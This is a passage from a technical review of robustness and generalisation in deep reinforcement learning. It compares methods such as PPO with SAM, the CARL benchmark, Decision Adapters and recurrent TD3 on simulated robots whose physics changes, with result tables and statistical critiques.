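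The small network raised the score by 22 per cent on average, although its training included no variation. This fits the idea that the standard network had spare capacity and used it to specialise in the default robot. The structured network raised the score on three tasks and lowered it on two, but a smaller version with 16-unit layers beat plain PPO on all five. The entropy bonus raised the score by 24 per cent on average and did especially well on Walker2d. Adversarial noise lowered the score on four of the five tasks.

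No remedy or basic algorithm was best on every task. TRPO had the highest score on Walker2d, but PPO beat it on both pendulums. Training with noisy observations nearly doubled HalfCheetah's score under changed physics, to 3,589, but cut the double pendulum's from 7,014 to 1,179.

### Seven points per correlation

Zhao and colleagues then compared seven variants of PPO. For each task and kind of disturbance, they calculated the correlation between the variants' training returns and AUC scores. A coefficient of −1 would mean that robustness falls in a straight line as training return rises, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

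| Task | Observation noise | Action noise | Environment noise | Domain shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | −0.76 | −0.72 | −0.46 | −0.42 |
| Hopper | −0.20 | −0.35 | −0.47 | −0.42 |
| HalfCheetah | −0.95 | −0.84 | −0.05 | −0.48 |
| Single pendulum | −0.13 | −0.58 | −0.67 | −0.63 |
| Double pendulum | −0.03 | −0.73 | 0.03 | 0.32 |

Eighteen of the 20 coefficients are negative, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that choosing by training return will often select the least robust algorithm. But each coefficient is very noisy because it is based on only seven points. The table of critical values in *Appendix D* gives a threshold of 0.754 for seven points at the 5 per cent level. Only three coefficients exceed it in magnitude: Walker2d and HalfCheetah with observation noise, and HalfCheetah with action noise. One in 20 would be expected to do so by chance, though HalfCheetah's −0.95 is too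 strong to dismiss as luck.

None of the coefficients for changed physics is statistically significant, whether the physics changes at every step or stays changed for the episode. For example, HalfCheetah's coefficient of −0.48 under domain shifts has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.91 to +0.43. Pooling the five domain-shift coefficients as if they were independent gives a p-value of about 0.10, which overstates the evidence because the same seven variants appear in every task. The evidence for a negative relationship is decent for noise in some tasks but weak for changed physics.

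Training return is also an imperfect measure of how well the finished policy performs. PPO trained on the default Walker2d averaged 3,129 in training but about 3,725 in tests with the same physics, probably because it picks its actions partly at random while it learns. An entropy bonus adds to this randomness, so it could reduce a variant's training return without making the finished policy worse at the default task. This may explain some of the negative correlation.

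Tracking a single algorithm through training gives more direct evidence of overfitting. On Walker2d, PPO's training return and test AUC rose together at first, but the policy began to overfit as training continued. This supports checking robustness during training, even if ranking seven finished variants is not enough to establish how the two measures are related.

### What held-out seeds miss

The same Walker2d policies would pass a test on held-out random seeds. Their average return was higher on new seeds than in training, so the generalisation gap was negative, but they lost a third of their return at σ = 0.4.

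Zhang and colleagues used held-out seeds to test whether agents had memorised starting positions and goals. They found little overfitting on some simple tasks. PPO generalised well on Reacher, in which a two-link arm moves to a target, and about ten training seeds were enough for Acrobot.

To test whether policies could memorise random rewards, they divided the states of each task into bins and multiplied the reward in some bins by a random number between −1 and 1. On Thrower, policies trained on a single seed easily learned the random rewards. With 100 seeds this was much harder, and the policies mainly learned the true reward instead.

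However, extra seeds add no information about a heavier robot, since every seed uses the same mass. Zhang and colleagues tried to make the network learn the physics explicitly by adding outputs that predicted the next state and reward, but the gap on Thrower grew and a new one appeared on Reacher.

### Higher scores and robustness together

*Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Yoon, 2025) reports that combining PPO with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) improved both training return and robustness, which would be unexpected if the two conflicted. SAM is a form of regularisation that looks for network weights whose performance changes little when the weights change slightly. At each step, it moves the weights a short distance in the direction that hurts performance most, calculates the update there, and applies it to the original weights.

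Lee and Yoon trained every policy with default physics, using five random seeds, then scaled the torso mass from 0.5 to 1.5 times its default. They included RARL, Pinto and colleagues' method of training against an adversary. These are the returns at the default mass and at 1.2 times that mass:

| Task | PPO | RARL | PPO with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 4,957 → 782 | 4,393 → 4,343 | 5,205 → 5,284 |
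| Hopper | 3,215 → 1,556 | 3,136 → 3,078 | 3,499 → 3,508 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,837 → 3,865 | 6,561 → 6,016 | 6,562 → 6,210 |

PPO with SAM has the highest return in every column of masses, so a high default score and robustness can go together. On Walker2d, however, the default score predicted robustness poorly. Plain PPO's return was more than 500 higher than RARL's at the default mass, but it fell by 84 per cent when the torso was a fifth heavier, while RARL's fell by about 1 per cent. RARL was less robust to changes in friction, losing 36 per cent of its return on Walker2d when friction was reduced by 12 per cent.

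Lee and Yoon prove a link between flatness and robustness to wrong actions, but offer only an intuitive argument for changed physics. The cart shows that the second link is not guaranteed. If training uses k = 1 and SAM moves the gain *g* by up to ρ, the largest squared error after one step from x = 1 is

(|1 − g| + ρ)²

This is smallest at g = 1, so SAM would leave the fragile rule a = −x unchanged. The evidence that SAM helps walking robots is therefore experimental, and the experiment included no comparison with a policy trained on varied physics.

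Other regularisers have also improved robustness. *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2025) added a reward for regular movements that can be predicted from earlier ones, such as a steady gait. In simulated robots, this improved both the return on the original tasks and robustness to changed dynamics. *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (2025) reports that its method had the highest returns of those compared on six walking tasks when the body mass changed.

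Learning and robustness do conflict when training requires a fixed amount of robustness. In *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a large fixed requirement hindered learning and a small one gave too little protection. Starting with a small requirement and raising it as the policy improved eased the trade-off. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reports robustness to changed physical parameters with no loss of return in the training setting, although most of the methods still failed on the pendulum task when the cart was much heavier.

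### Whether larger networks are more fragile

Zhao and colleagues' result for small networks is hard to apply to current practice, because even their "large" network was tiny. *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025) reports that larger networks now do better on standard control tasks, provided researchers add regularisation such as weight decay, which discourages large weights. BRO, one of the leading methods, enlarges the critic, which guides training but does not choose the robot's actions afterwards. Such results mostly don't show whether larger networks are robust. The benchmarks in *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for instance, score average return or success on the standard tasks.

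A network's architecture may matter more than its number of weights. *Articulated-Body Dynamics Network* (2026) describes a policy network that passes information between body parts in the order that physics calculations combine their inertia. It performed better than other architectures on robots with up to twice the default mass, and an orthogonality constraint on the network significantly improved the result.

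In the drone work of Eschmann and colleagues, too, a larger network did not mean a more robust policy. They gave the 1,000 specialist policies, each for a single drone, networks about 55 times larger than the final adaptive policy's, because large networks made training more stable.

Veselý, Todorov and Sabatelli (2025), in *On The Presence of Double-Descent in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, suggest that very large networks may regularise themselves, with performance on new cases getting worse and then better as training continues. They base this on how random the policy's actions were during training on FrozenLake, a small grid game. They list tests in unfamiliar environments as the next step.

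## Telling the agent the parameters: the CARL benchmark

Packer and colleagues hid the physical parameters from their agents, so an agent may score low in their test either because it hasn't learned a skill that works on different robots or because it lacks the information to choose the right action. The cart with a variable motor is an example of the second problem. The right push from position *x* is −x/k, so no rule that uses only *x* can be right for two values of *k*.

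### The principle of unchanged optimality

Irpan and Song (2019) argue in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* that a benchmark should allow at least one policy that is optimal in every training and test environment. Image classification meets this condition because a photograph of a dog still shows a dog when its brightness changes, so one classifier can label every version correctly. Changing a simulator's random seed also meets it, because the best policy for the original task is the best from every starting position.

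Changing gravity or friction usually breaks the condition, because a walking robot's joint positions and speeds at one moment don't reveal either one. If weak and strong gravity call for different actions, a policy without memory must choose the wrong action under at least one of them. Irpan and Song add that the best policy for a small sample of training environments may then be a compromise specific to that sample. Even perfect training could therefore produce a policy that is not the best for the full range.

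In *Contextualize Me*, Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2022) sketch a proof that only a policy given the parameters is guaranteed to be able to act optimally in every environment. Any two environments either share an optimal policy or have a conflict state, which the agent can reach in both but where the best actions differ. If there is no conflict state, the best policy for the first environment becomes optimal in both once it includes the second environment's best actions for states that occur only there. If there is one, a policy given only the state will choose the wrong action there in one of the environments.

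Such conflicts can reduce an agent's reward a little or a lot. *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies* (Beukman, Jarvis and colleagues, 2023) analyses an agent that must reach one of *N* targets without knowing which one is correct. If the targets are very far apart, the agent has to visit them in turn, and its expected discounted reward is at most about 1/N of the optimum. If the targets overlap, it can go straight to the overlap and get more than γ^τ of the optimum, where γ is the discount per step and τ is the number of steps needed to cross a target's radius. With γ = 0.99 and τ = 5, this lower bound is about 95 per cent, however many targets there are. The same analysis applies if the target stays fixed and the hidden parameter rotates the agent's controls. Making a leg slightly heavier is probably closer to the case of overlapping targets,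 and reversing a motor is probably closer to the case of distant ones.

Irpan and Song accept that the best average return may be enough if the aim is a robust policy, as it was for EPOpt and RARL. Adding the parameters to the agent's observations would restore unchanged optimality, but Irpan and Song call this option "conceptual but impractical".

Deployed systems rarely know their own friction or load. In *CARL*, Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2021) note that an agent may know about a broken leg, have only a noisy measurement of the floor's friction, and have no way to observe the mass of an external object. Hiding the parameters is therefore realistic, and failures caused by missing information still count. But a test that only hides the parameters cannot separate these failures from others. Running it with visible parameters as well gives an estimate of how much the missing information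 reduces performance, provided that the agent learns to use the information.

### What CARL contains

CARL (Context Adaptive Reinforcement Learning) is a software library that makes this comparison possible. The version in *Contextualize Me* has about 20 tasks and 145 adjustable parameters, nearly all of which affect the dynamics. The tasks include CartPole, Pendulum, MountainCar, Acrobot, a lunar lander, and walking robots from two other collections, Brax and the DeepMind Control Suite. They also include designing RNA molecules and playing Super Mario levels.

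These are some of the physical parameters and their default values:

| Task | Gravity | Friction | Mass | Motors and joints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 9.8 | none | Cart 1.0, pole 0.1 | Push force 10 |
| HalfCheetah (Brax) | 9.8 | 0.6 | Torso 9.46 | Joint stiffness 15,000, joint damping 20 |
| Ant (Brax) | 9.8 | 0.6 | Torso 10 | Motor strength 300, joint stiffness 5,000, joint damping 35 |

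The user decides whether the agent sees all the parameters, only those that vary, or none. The values normally stay fixed within an episode, although *Dynamic Context Scheduling* (2026) describes an open-source extension in which they change over time.

CARL lets each study choose its own test ranges. Ant's torso mass, for example, can take any value above 0.1. In the 2021 experiments, Benjamins and colleagues drew 100 values of one parameter from a normal distribution around its default, with a standard deviation of 10, 25 or 50 per cent of that default. In the 2022 experiments, they mostly drew 128 settings from uniform ranges. Scores from two studies that use CARL may therefore not be comparable, which is the problem Packer et al. had tried to solve by fixing their ranges.

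### Agents with visible and hidden parameters

On CartPole, Benjamins and colleagues trained one agent on 64 pole lengths between 0.25 and 0.75 without telling it the length. They also trained a separate specialist on each length. The general agent scored at least 30 points lower on average and completed around 40 per cent fewer episodes. This comparison still doesn't separate the two causes, because each specialist in effect knows its pole length and also has only one pole to learn.

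A more direct comparison is between agents of the same kind that do and don't see the parameters, and the results were mixed. On a two-legged walker moving through a fluid of varying viscosity, the agents that saw parameters learned faster and reached a higher return, while the agent that saw none failed much more often in tests. The agent that saw only the viscosity did better in tests than the one that saw every parameter. On Pendulum, with lengths from 1 to 2.2 times the default, seeing the length made no meaningful difference on average, but the agent that couldn't see it did far better on some test lengths.

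In the 2021 paper, Benjamins and colleagues tested extrapolation by having agents land a spacecraft under different gravities. They drew the training gravities from a normal distribution with a mean of 3.7 m/s², the gravity of Mars, and a standard deviation of 1.45. On Mars and the Moon, both well within this distribution, agents that were given the value of gravity earned more reward and crashed less than agents that were not. Both kinds of agent managed some landings on Earth and Neptune, where gravity is much stronger, but they crashed more often, so knowing the value of gravity did not make agents reliable at values they had never trained on.

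Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad (2024), in *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, provide figures for four CARL tasks. They used soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that learns from stored experience, and varied one parameter per task over five or six training values. The scores are areas under the learning curve, averaged over ten runs, so they reflect both the speed of learning and the return reached during training. Higher is better:

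| Task | Parameter and training range | Hidden | Visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Time step, 0.007 to 0.057 | 287,170 | 283,847 |
| Pendulum | Length, 0.07 to 1.58 | −115,649 | −80,745 |
| MountainCar | Engine power, −5 to 5 | 1,722 | 1,104,599 |
| Ant | Torso mass, 25 to 75 | 57,552 | −20,673 |

MountainCar is the clearest case of missing information. A negative power reverses the engine, so a policy that receives only the car's position and speed cannot determine which direction a push will go. On CartPole, giving the agent the parameters did not improve performance.

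The very different ranges of pendulum length may explain why the Pendulum result looks inconsistent with the earlier one. The effect of a given turning force on a pendulum is inversely proportional to the square of its length. This effect varies by a factor of about 5 over the range that Benjamins and colleagues used and about 500 over this one, so a single compromise across all lengths should reduce performance much more here.

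The Ant results show that giving an agent the parameters can hurt its performance. The agent could have matched the one that wasn't given the mass by ignoring that input, but it didn't learn to do so. The scale of the input may be one cause, since Ndir and colleagues describe simply appending the mass, a number between 25 and 75, to the observations. Beukman and colleagues rescaled their parameters to at most 1 in training, and their own agent did worse when badly scaled values made this input very large. Training was also short, since the listed settings give 30,000 time steps, equivalent to only 30 full-length Ant episodes.

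Visible parameters may also be redundant. In *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026) measure "predictive headroom", which is how much knowing a hidden parameter improves the best possible prediction of the next state from the current state and action. In one of their tasks, a force pulls a moving point towards one of four hidden corners. If all four corners seemed equally likely, knowing the right one would improve the prediction by 1.006 nats (a unit of information). The measured headroom was only 0.109 nats, because the point's position and velocity already revealed most of that information. Moving the point to a random position and stopping it every ten steps raised the headroom to 0.473 nats.

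Headroom was also low in a grid world where moves sometimes fail, but for a different reason. The probability of failure had little effect on the predictions in any state. Smirnov and colleagues used random actions and measured predictions rather than returns, so their results suggest why visible parameters might not help but do not explain any particular CARL score.

### Interpolating in one parameter and extrapolating in another

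Packer et al.'s extreme version made every parameter extreme at once and left out robots with just one unusual value. CARL can test these mixed cases because the user sets each parameter's range separately. Benjamins and colleagues did this on CartPole with pole length and update interval, the time between the agent's decisions:

| | Length inside training range | Length outside |
|---|---|---|
| Interval inside training range | Interpolates in both | Extrapolates in length only |
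| Interval outside | Extrapolates in interval only | Extrapolates in both |

They followed Kirk and colleagues in comparing three shapes of training set. A rectangle includes every combination of values from the two ranges. In a pair of bands, one parameter varies widely while the other varies only a little. In a pair of lines, one parameter varies while the other stays fixed at a single value. The bands and lines leave out combinations such as a long pole with a long interval, so they also test combinatorial interpolation.

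For each shape, Benjamins and colleagues drew 1,000 training settings and 1,000 test settings, and trained ten agents of each kind. With the rectangle, both kinds did fairly well inside the training range and in quite large areas outside it, though the visible agent did so over a larger area. Long intervals combined with extreme pole lengths were the hardest. Neither agent reliably handled combinations left out of the training set.

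The visible agent's advantage at long intervals was greatest with the lines, the narrowest training set, which Benjamins and colleagues found counterintuitive. The advantage is also hard to attribute to better information, because by their description the visible agent received the pole length and gravity but not the interval. When they varied gravity and pole length together instead, the hidden agent did much better, and they suspect that the two effects cancel out.

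### Using the parameters to change the network

Appending mass to a list of joint angles treats it as one more observation, although it plays a different role: it determines how the robot will respond to an action. Beukman and colleagues built this difference into the network with what they call a Decision Adapter:

1. The policy's first layers turn the state into a list of features, in the same way for every robot.
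2. A second network, called a hypernetwork, takes the physical parameters and outputs the weights of a small adapter network.
3. The adapter computes a correction to the features and adds it to them.
4. The policy's last layer turns the corrected features into an action.

They compared this with an agent that wasn't given the parameters, an agent with the parameters appended to its input, and cGate, an earlier design that multiplies each feature by a number computed from the parameters. All of them used SAC and had networks of similar size.

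Their simplest task is essentially the cart with a motor that can also run backwards. The agents trained at motor strengths of −5, −1, 1 and 5 and were tested from −10 to 10. The unaware agent failed, while the adapter averaged about 190 out of a possible 200 and extrapolated best. When Beukman and colleagues trained on 1 and 5 and tested only from 0 to 10, the unaware agent was only slightly worse than the agent with the appended parameter, so most of its trouble had come from the reversal rather than the range of strengths.

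On CartPole with varying pole lengths, the unaware agent eventually did about as well as the others, so it had enough information to learn a good policy. But it needed more than 600,000 steps to average a return of 400 out of 500, while agents that used the adapter, cGate or an appended parameter needed fewer than 100,000. On Ant, with training masses of 5, 35 and 75, the unaware agent did worse because it could not handle both light and heavy bodies well.

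Beukman and colleagues also added up to 100 irrelevant inputs, which were always 1 in training and 0 in the test. On CartPole, the adapter with 100 of these inputs did significantly better than the appended-parameter agent with 20, and the pattern was similar on Ant. Part of this advantage comes from the switch from 1 to 0. When the irrelevant inputs followed the same distribution in training and testing, the differences on the motor task were much smaller. The adapter also did only about as well as the appended-parameter agent when the values of the real parameters were noisy, as they could be for a robot that has to measure its own friction.

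### Estimating the parameters with a separate encoder

An agent can use an encoder in place of the true parameter values. The encoder is a network that summarises recent transitions in a few numbers for the policy. Researchers often train the encoder to help predict the next state, then freeze it and train the policy. Ndir and colleagues argue that an encoder trained this way captures details of the physics that the policy does not need. They trained the encoder and policy together, so that the policy's errors also adjusted the encoder. Their encoder reduces 20 past transitions to two numbers. It starts each test episode with no information and uses only transitions from that episode.

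In the test scores below, 0 is the score of a random agent and 1 is that of an agent trained only at the default value. Each figure is an interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the results:

| Task | Interpolation: joint | Interpolation: prediction | Extrapolation: joint | Extrapolation: prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.09 | 1.01 |
| Pendulum | 1.01 | 0.47 | −0.03 | −0.48 |
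| MountainCar | 0.32 | 0.58 | −0.12 | 0.55 |
| Ant | 1.04 | 0.93 | 1.06 | 0.95 |

Joint training beat the prediction-trained encoder on three tasks, but its best scores were only slightly above 1. On CartPole and Ant, an agent trained at a single default value would have done almost as well. On Pendulum, the joint method extrapolated no better than a random agent.

The order was reversed on MountainCar, where the joint method had by far the better learning curve (an area under the curve of 510,677 against 103,512) but did worse in the test. It seems to have overfitted to the six training values.

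Training in a simulator can use the true physical parameters even when the deployed robot won't have access to them. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (2025) applies this idea to simulated car racing. An expert policy receives the true parameters during training, and a second policy learns to act from the recent history of observations and actions. Among methods without access to the parameters at test time, SPARC had the fastest laps with unfamiliar vehicles on two of three tracks and completed the most laps overall.

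Röder, Benad and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder to predict movements. In *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization*, they report that their agent often extrapolated better than agents given the true parameters.

Benad, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) combined such an encoder with a hypernetwork in *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts*. The encoder reduces a short window of movements to eight numbers, which the hypernetwork turns into adapter weights shared by the policy, the critic and the model that predicts movements. Only prediction errors train the encoder and hypernetwork, the opposite of what Ndir and colleagues recommend.

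On held-out settings, this method scored on average 58.1 per cent higher than domain randomisation. It also beat two agents that knew the true parameters, the one with appended parameters by 11.5 per cent and the Decision Adapter by 4.6 per cent. An agent can therefore do better with a good estimate than with the true values if its network uses the estimate better.

The large lead over domain randomisation is weaker evidence about ordinary changes in mass or friction, because Benad and colleagues designed their benchmark around reversed and swapped motors, where any policy without memory or parameter information must do badly in some settings. Only five of the environments are limited to changes in ordinary physical parameters such as friction, gravity and motor strength. The emphasis on reversed motors may also explain the disagreement over how to train an encoder, since the only task where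 prediction did best for Ndir and colleagues, MountainCar, was also the only one with a reversible engine.

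## Letting the agent infer the parameters: recurrent agents on the same test, Ni et al. (2022)

An agent with memory can infer the physical parameters from its own movements, so nobody has to supply them. Packer et al.'s recurrent agents mostly failed to do this, and Packer et al. blamed the difficulty of training recurrent networks. Ni et al. argued that these networks could work if they were built and trained differently, and tested a redesigned recurrent agent on two of Packer et al.'s six tasks, Hopper and HalfCheetah.

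### Why randomised physics calls for memory

An ordinary Markov decision process has at least one optimal policy that needs no memory, because the current state contains everything that affects what happens next. If the simulator draws a new mass for each episode and hides it from the agent, the agent's current observation no longer contains all of that information. The task is then a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the best action can depend on the whole history of observations and actions. Ni and colleagues point out that researchers who randomise the physics create a POMDP but have usually trained memoryless policies on it.

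Hidden physics is a fairly easy kind of POMDP because the parameters stay the same throughout an episode, so evidence about them accumulates. Suppose the cart from the background section may also stand on a slope, which adds a constant drift *w* to every movement:

x′ = x + k·a + w

The cart starts at x = 1, and a push of −0.8 moves it to 0.5. This could mean a weak motor on level ground (k = 0.625, w = 0) or a normal motor on a slope (k = 1, w = 0.3). A second push of −0.4 moves the cart from 0.5 to 0.4. Subtracting one movement from the other removes the drift:

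k = (−0.5 + 0.1) / (−0.8 + 0.4) = 1

So w = 0.3, and a push of −0.7 now puts the cart on the mark. With two equal pushes, the agent could not have told the two explanations apart, so what an agent can learn depends on how it acts.

More history does not always help much. On level ground with *k* = 1, the rule a = −0.8x produces pushes of −0.8, −0.16, −0.032 and so on. If every measurement of movement has the same typical error, the information each push gives about *k* is proportional to the square of the push, so the first push provides 96 per cent of the information in the episode. A walking robot produces evidence for as long as it moves, but it also measures several joints at every step.

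A recurrent network has to learn both to estimate what is hidden (inference) and to act on the estimate (control). Ni and colleagues trained both together using only the reward, with no separate target for the physical parameters.

### What Ni et al. changed

The agent that Ni and colleagues used for Hopper and HalfCheetah differs from Packer et al.'s recurrent agents in most respects:

| | Packer et al.: recurrent A2C and PPO | Ni et al. |
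|---|---|---|
| Memory | One LSTM of 256 units, shared by actor and critic | Separate LSTMs of 128 units |
| Algorithm | A2C or PPO | TD3 |
| Inputs | States | States |
| Length of training sequences | 5 to 15 steps (A2C), 128 to 512 steps (PPO) | 64 steps |
| Training | 15,000 episodes | 3 million time steps |

When the actor and critic share an LSTM, both of their errors change the same weights. In a toy task with a hidden goal, Ni and colleagues found that an agent with a shared network failed to learn, while one with separate networks succeeded. The shared network's gradients were very large, which suggests that the two sets of errors conflicted. Separate networks also did better on a pendulum whose angle was hidden.

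Neither experiment varied the physics, so they only suggest why Packer et al.'s agents struggled. Sharing an LSTM cannot be enough to make an agent fail, because recurrent A2C also shared its LSTM and succeeded in every test episode on the default CartPole and Pendulum.

TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient) is an off-policy algorithm, so it can store its experience and learn from it repeatedly, whereas A2C and PPO use each batch for one round of updates and then discard it. TD3's critics estimate the return of taking a given action in a given situation, and training moves the actor towards actions with higher estimates. Two critics make separate estimates, and TD3 uses the lower one to avoid overestimating the return.

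SAC, which is off-policy like TD3, sometimes performed better. On a four-legged robot with hidden velocities, replacing TD3 with SAC raised the return from 311 to 2,124. Ni and colleagues also describe the choice between the two algorithms as crucial on the Hopper generalisation task.

**Inputs.** For Hopper and HalfCheetah, the best variant received only states, not its previous actions. This is surprising because a recurrent agent would seem to need both. The cart's motor strength, for example, is easy to calculate from a push and the resulting movement. Previous actions may be unnecessary as input because TD3's policy is deterministic. Apart from the exploration noise added in training, its past actions follow from its past observations, so the network can in principle reconstruct them. This is harder with Packer et al.'s policies, which chose actions partly at random.

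Extra inputs help when they give the agent information it can't otherwise observe. On a two-legged walker with hidden velocities, adding the previous reward to the agent's inputs raised the return from 982 to 1,345, probably because the reward depends on speed.

**Length of history.** Ni and colleagues tried training sequences of 5, 64 and more than 100 steps. They found that the best length depended on the task, and they recommend starting with a medium length.

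Ni et al.'s summary of earlier designs misdescribes Packer et al.'s agents in two places. It lists sequences of 128 to 512 steps for both A2C and PPO, but Packer et al. used 5 to 15 steps for A2C. It also lists separate networks for RL², but Packer et al. describe a single LSTM beneath both outputs. The first error matters more because it hides that a recurrent agent trained on short sequences had already done badly on Hopper.

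### The retest on Hopper and HalfCheetah

These are the success rates in per cent, with standard deviations over four runs for Ni et al. and five for Packer et al.:

| Task | Score | Ni et al.: recurrent TD3 | Packer et al.: EPOpt-PPO | Packer et al.: recurrent A2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Interpolation | 75.7 ± 13.8 | 80.8 ± 29.2 | 10.4 ± 15.1 |
| | Extrapolation | 29.9 ± 2.9 | 21.4 ± 16.6 | 1.3 ± 1.2 |
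| HalfCheetah | Interpolation | 98.9 ± 0.8 | 99.3 ± 0.9 | 74.7 ± 13.5 |
| | Extrapolation | 65.6 ± 1.1 | 53.4 ± 9.4 | 43.0 ± 7.8 |

Ni et al.'s recurrent agent did far better than Packer et al.'s, especially on Hopper, so the earlier low scores did not show a general limit of recurrent policies. On Interpolation it roughly matched EPOpt-PPO, the strongest specialised method in the original study, and on Extrapolation it had higher average scores.

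The recurrent agent's Extrapolation lead over EPOpt-PPO is clearer on HalfCheetah, where it is 12.2 points, or nearly three standard errors. On Hopper it is 8.5 points, only slightly more than one standard error. EPOpt-PPO's successful Hopper runs probably averaged about 36 per cent, more than the recurrent agent's 29.9, so the recurrent agent may lead on Hopper because it trained more reliably.

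### How even the comparison is

Ni and colleagues copied EPOpt-PPO's scores from the earlier paper instead of rerunning it. The simulator should be the same, since their code repository includes a software container adapted from Packer et al.'s, but the training and selection differed.

The recurrent agent trained for 3 million time steps, and Packer et al.'s agents for up to 15 million. EPOpt-PPO trained on more data than the recurrent agent if its 15,000 episodes averaged over 200 steps, which seems likely for a policy that learned to walk. That would make the recurrent agent's result more impressive, but the recurrent agent also updated its networks 600,000 times, while EPOpt-PPO had only 150 rounds of data collection and training.

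An early version of Ni et al.'s paper describes EPOpt-PPO as "trained to convergence", but Packer et al. stopped training every algorithm at 15,000 episodes. A longer run might have improved EPOpt-PPO's score.

Tuning probably favoured the recurrent agent. Packer et al. tried only three settings for feed-forward EPOpt-PPO and chose between them using the training version. Ni et al. compared variants with different algorithms, inputs and sequence lengths, then chose the one with the best final performance on the benchmark. They don't describe a separate set of robots for making this choice, so the best variant's score may be slightly too high. However, they limited the tuning by requiring the same variant for both robots.

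Ni et al. also averaged each run's score over the last fifth of training, whereas Packer et al. tested each finished policy on 1,000 episodes. Averaging over that period smooths out fluctuations, which may partly explain the recurrent agent's small standard deviations.

Ni and colleagues probably calculated the Extrapolation scores in the same way. They state that they followed Packer et al.'s practice, and their code has separate configurations for training on the default and random versions, each with tests on all three versions. These tests provide the three success rates that the original formula combines (DR, DE and RE), but the results table gives only the combined score.

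That makes it hard to tell whether the agent's ability to infer the physics explains its lead. As with RL², learning to infer the physics doesn't help in DR and DE, where all the training robots are identical. On HalfCheetah, a rise in DE from 20 to 37 per cent, with the other two rates unchanged, would raise a score of 53.4 to 65.6. In a later summary of the work, Ni and colleagues conclude from the Hopper result that "the task inference learned by RNN is generalizable", but they would need the RE rates to support this.

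EPOpt and the recurrent agent both train in a simulator whose parameters can be varied, and neither policy receives the parameter values. The suggestion in Ni et al. (2022) that the comparison favours EPOpt because it has access to the hidden parameters is therefore misleading.

### Five steps of history against 64

In one further experiment, Ni and colleagues shortened the training sequences from 64 steps to 5 and left everything else unchanged. The success rate for Hopper extrapolation rose from 0.292 to 0.415. (The table of final results gives 0.299 for what appears to be the same 64-step agent.)

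Here "history" means the length of the stored sequences used to train the network, which starts each sequence with an empty memory. This length does not necessarily limit the network's memory during the test, because a recurrent network can carry its hidden state through the whole episode.

The result fits the idea that a few movements reveal enough about a robot's physics. Short sequences are also easier to train on, since training does not have to propagate errors back through dozens of steps. A network trained on long histories may also overfit by learning patterns specific to the training robots. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

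The short history could also mean that memory contributed little. Packer et al.'s recurrent A2C trained on similarly short sequences and scored only 1.3 per cent on Hopper extrapolation, so sequence length alone does not explain the success. Much of the improvement may have come from TD3. A comparison with memoryless TD3 trained in the same way would be the most informative. Ni and colleagues did train memoryless agents, using whichever of TD3 or SAC did better on each task, but their table of final scores covers only the recurrent agent.

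The increase to 0.415 also needs some caution. Ni and colleagues selected it for a table of single changes that could significantly improve performance, and the table gives no standard deviation. The five-step version did not win the overall comparison, so it must have done worse on other scores in that comparison.

Surprisingly, the recurrent agent also sometimes beat an agent that received the true parameters. Within the training range, this could not happen if both agents had learned the best possible policy, because the state and the parameters together contain all the information needed to choose the best action. Ni and colleagues suggest that the informed agents were poorly tuned because they used the recurrent agents' training settings.

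Outside the training range, the informed agent has no such guarantee. A torso density of 1,400 is an unfamiliar input to a network trained on values up to 1,250. A recurrent agent observes only movements, and a robot with a dense torso and strong motors might move much like one from the training range. If the recurrent agent extrapolated better, that would not necessarily be a sign of bad tuning.

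### The worst tenth of robots: the comparison with MRPO

Ni and colleagues also tested their agent against a newer method for training robust policies. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Monotonic Robust Policy Optimization with Model Discrepancy*, wanted to improve the worst cases without giving up as much average performance as EPOpt can. Their method, MRPO, chooses its training robots as follows:

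1. Draw 100 robots at random and run one episode on each.
2. Find the robots with the lowest returns.
3. Keep each robot whose return exceeds the worst robot's return by at least κ times the distance between their parameters.
4. Update the policy with PPO on the robots that remain.

Suppose the worst robot earns 500 and κ is 100. A robot at distance 2 that earns 900 stays, because its lead of 400 is more than the required 200. A robot at distance 5 that earns 950 is dropped, because its lead of 450 is less than the required 500. MRPO therefore trains on robots similar to the worst one and on distant robots that the policy already controls well. In practice, Jiang and colleagues compare each robot with every robot in the worst tenth, not just the worst one.

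They prove that the worst-case return improves with every update, but the proof assumes that this return changes little from one update to the next. The practical algorithm also uses the distance between parameter values as a stand-in for the difference in how the robots move.

The tests use Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, adapted from Packer et al.'s code. Only density and friction vary, and the test values come from the same ranges as the training values, so the tests measure interpolation. Ni and colleagues ran MRPO for more than 15 million time steps and their own agent for 3 million. They report that their agent had a higher average return, both over all robots and over the worst tenth, although they trained it only to maximise the overall average.

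The returns that Jiang and colleagues had published lead to a different conclusion. They also include PPO with ordinary domain randomisation and PPO trained on only the worst tenth of episodes, which is their version of EPOpt:

| Task | Score | Ni et al.: recurrent TD3 | Jiang et al.: MRPO | Jiang et al.: randomised PPO | Jiang et al.: worst episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Average | 2,392 | 2,257 | 2,250 | 1,903 |
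| | Worst tenth | 1,169 | 2,048 | 1,254 | 1,440 |
| HalfCheetah | Average | 2,278 | 2,537 | 2,970 | 1,810 |
| | Worst tenth | 1,587 | 2,167 | 1,883 | 1,279 |
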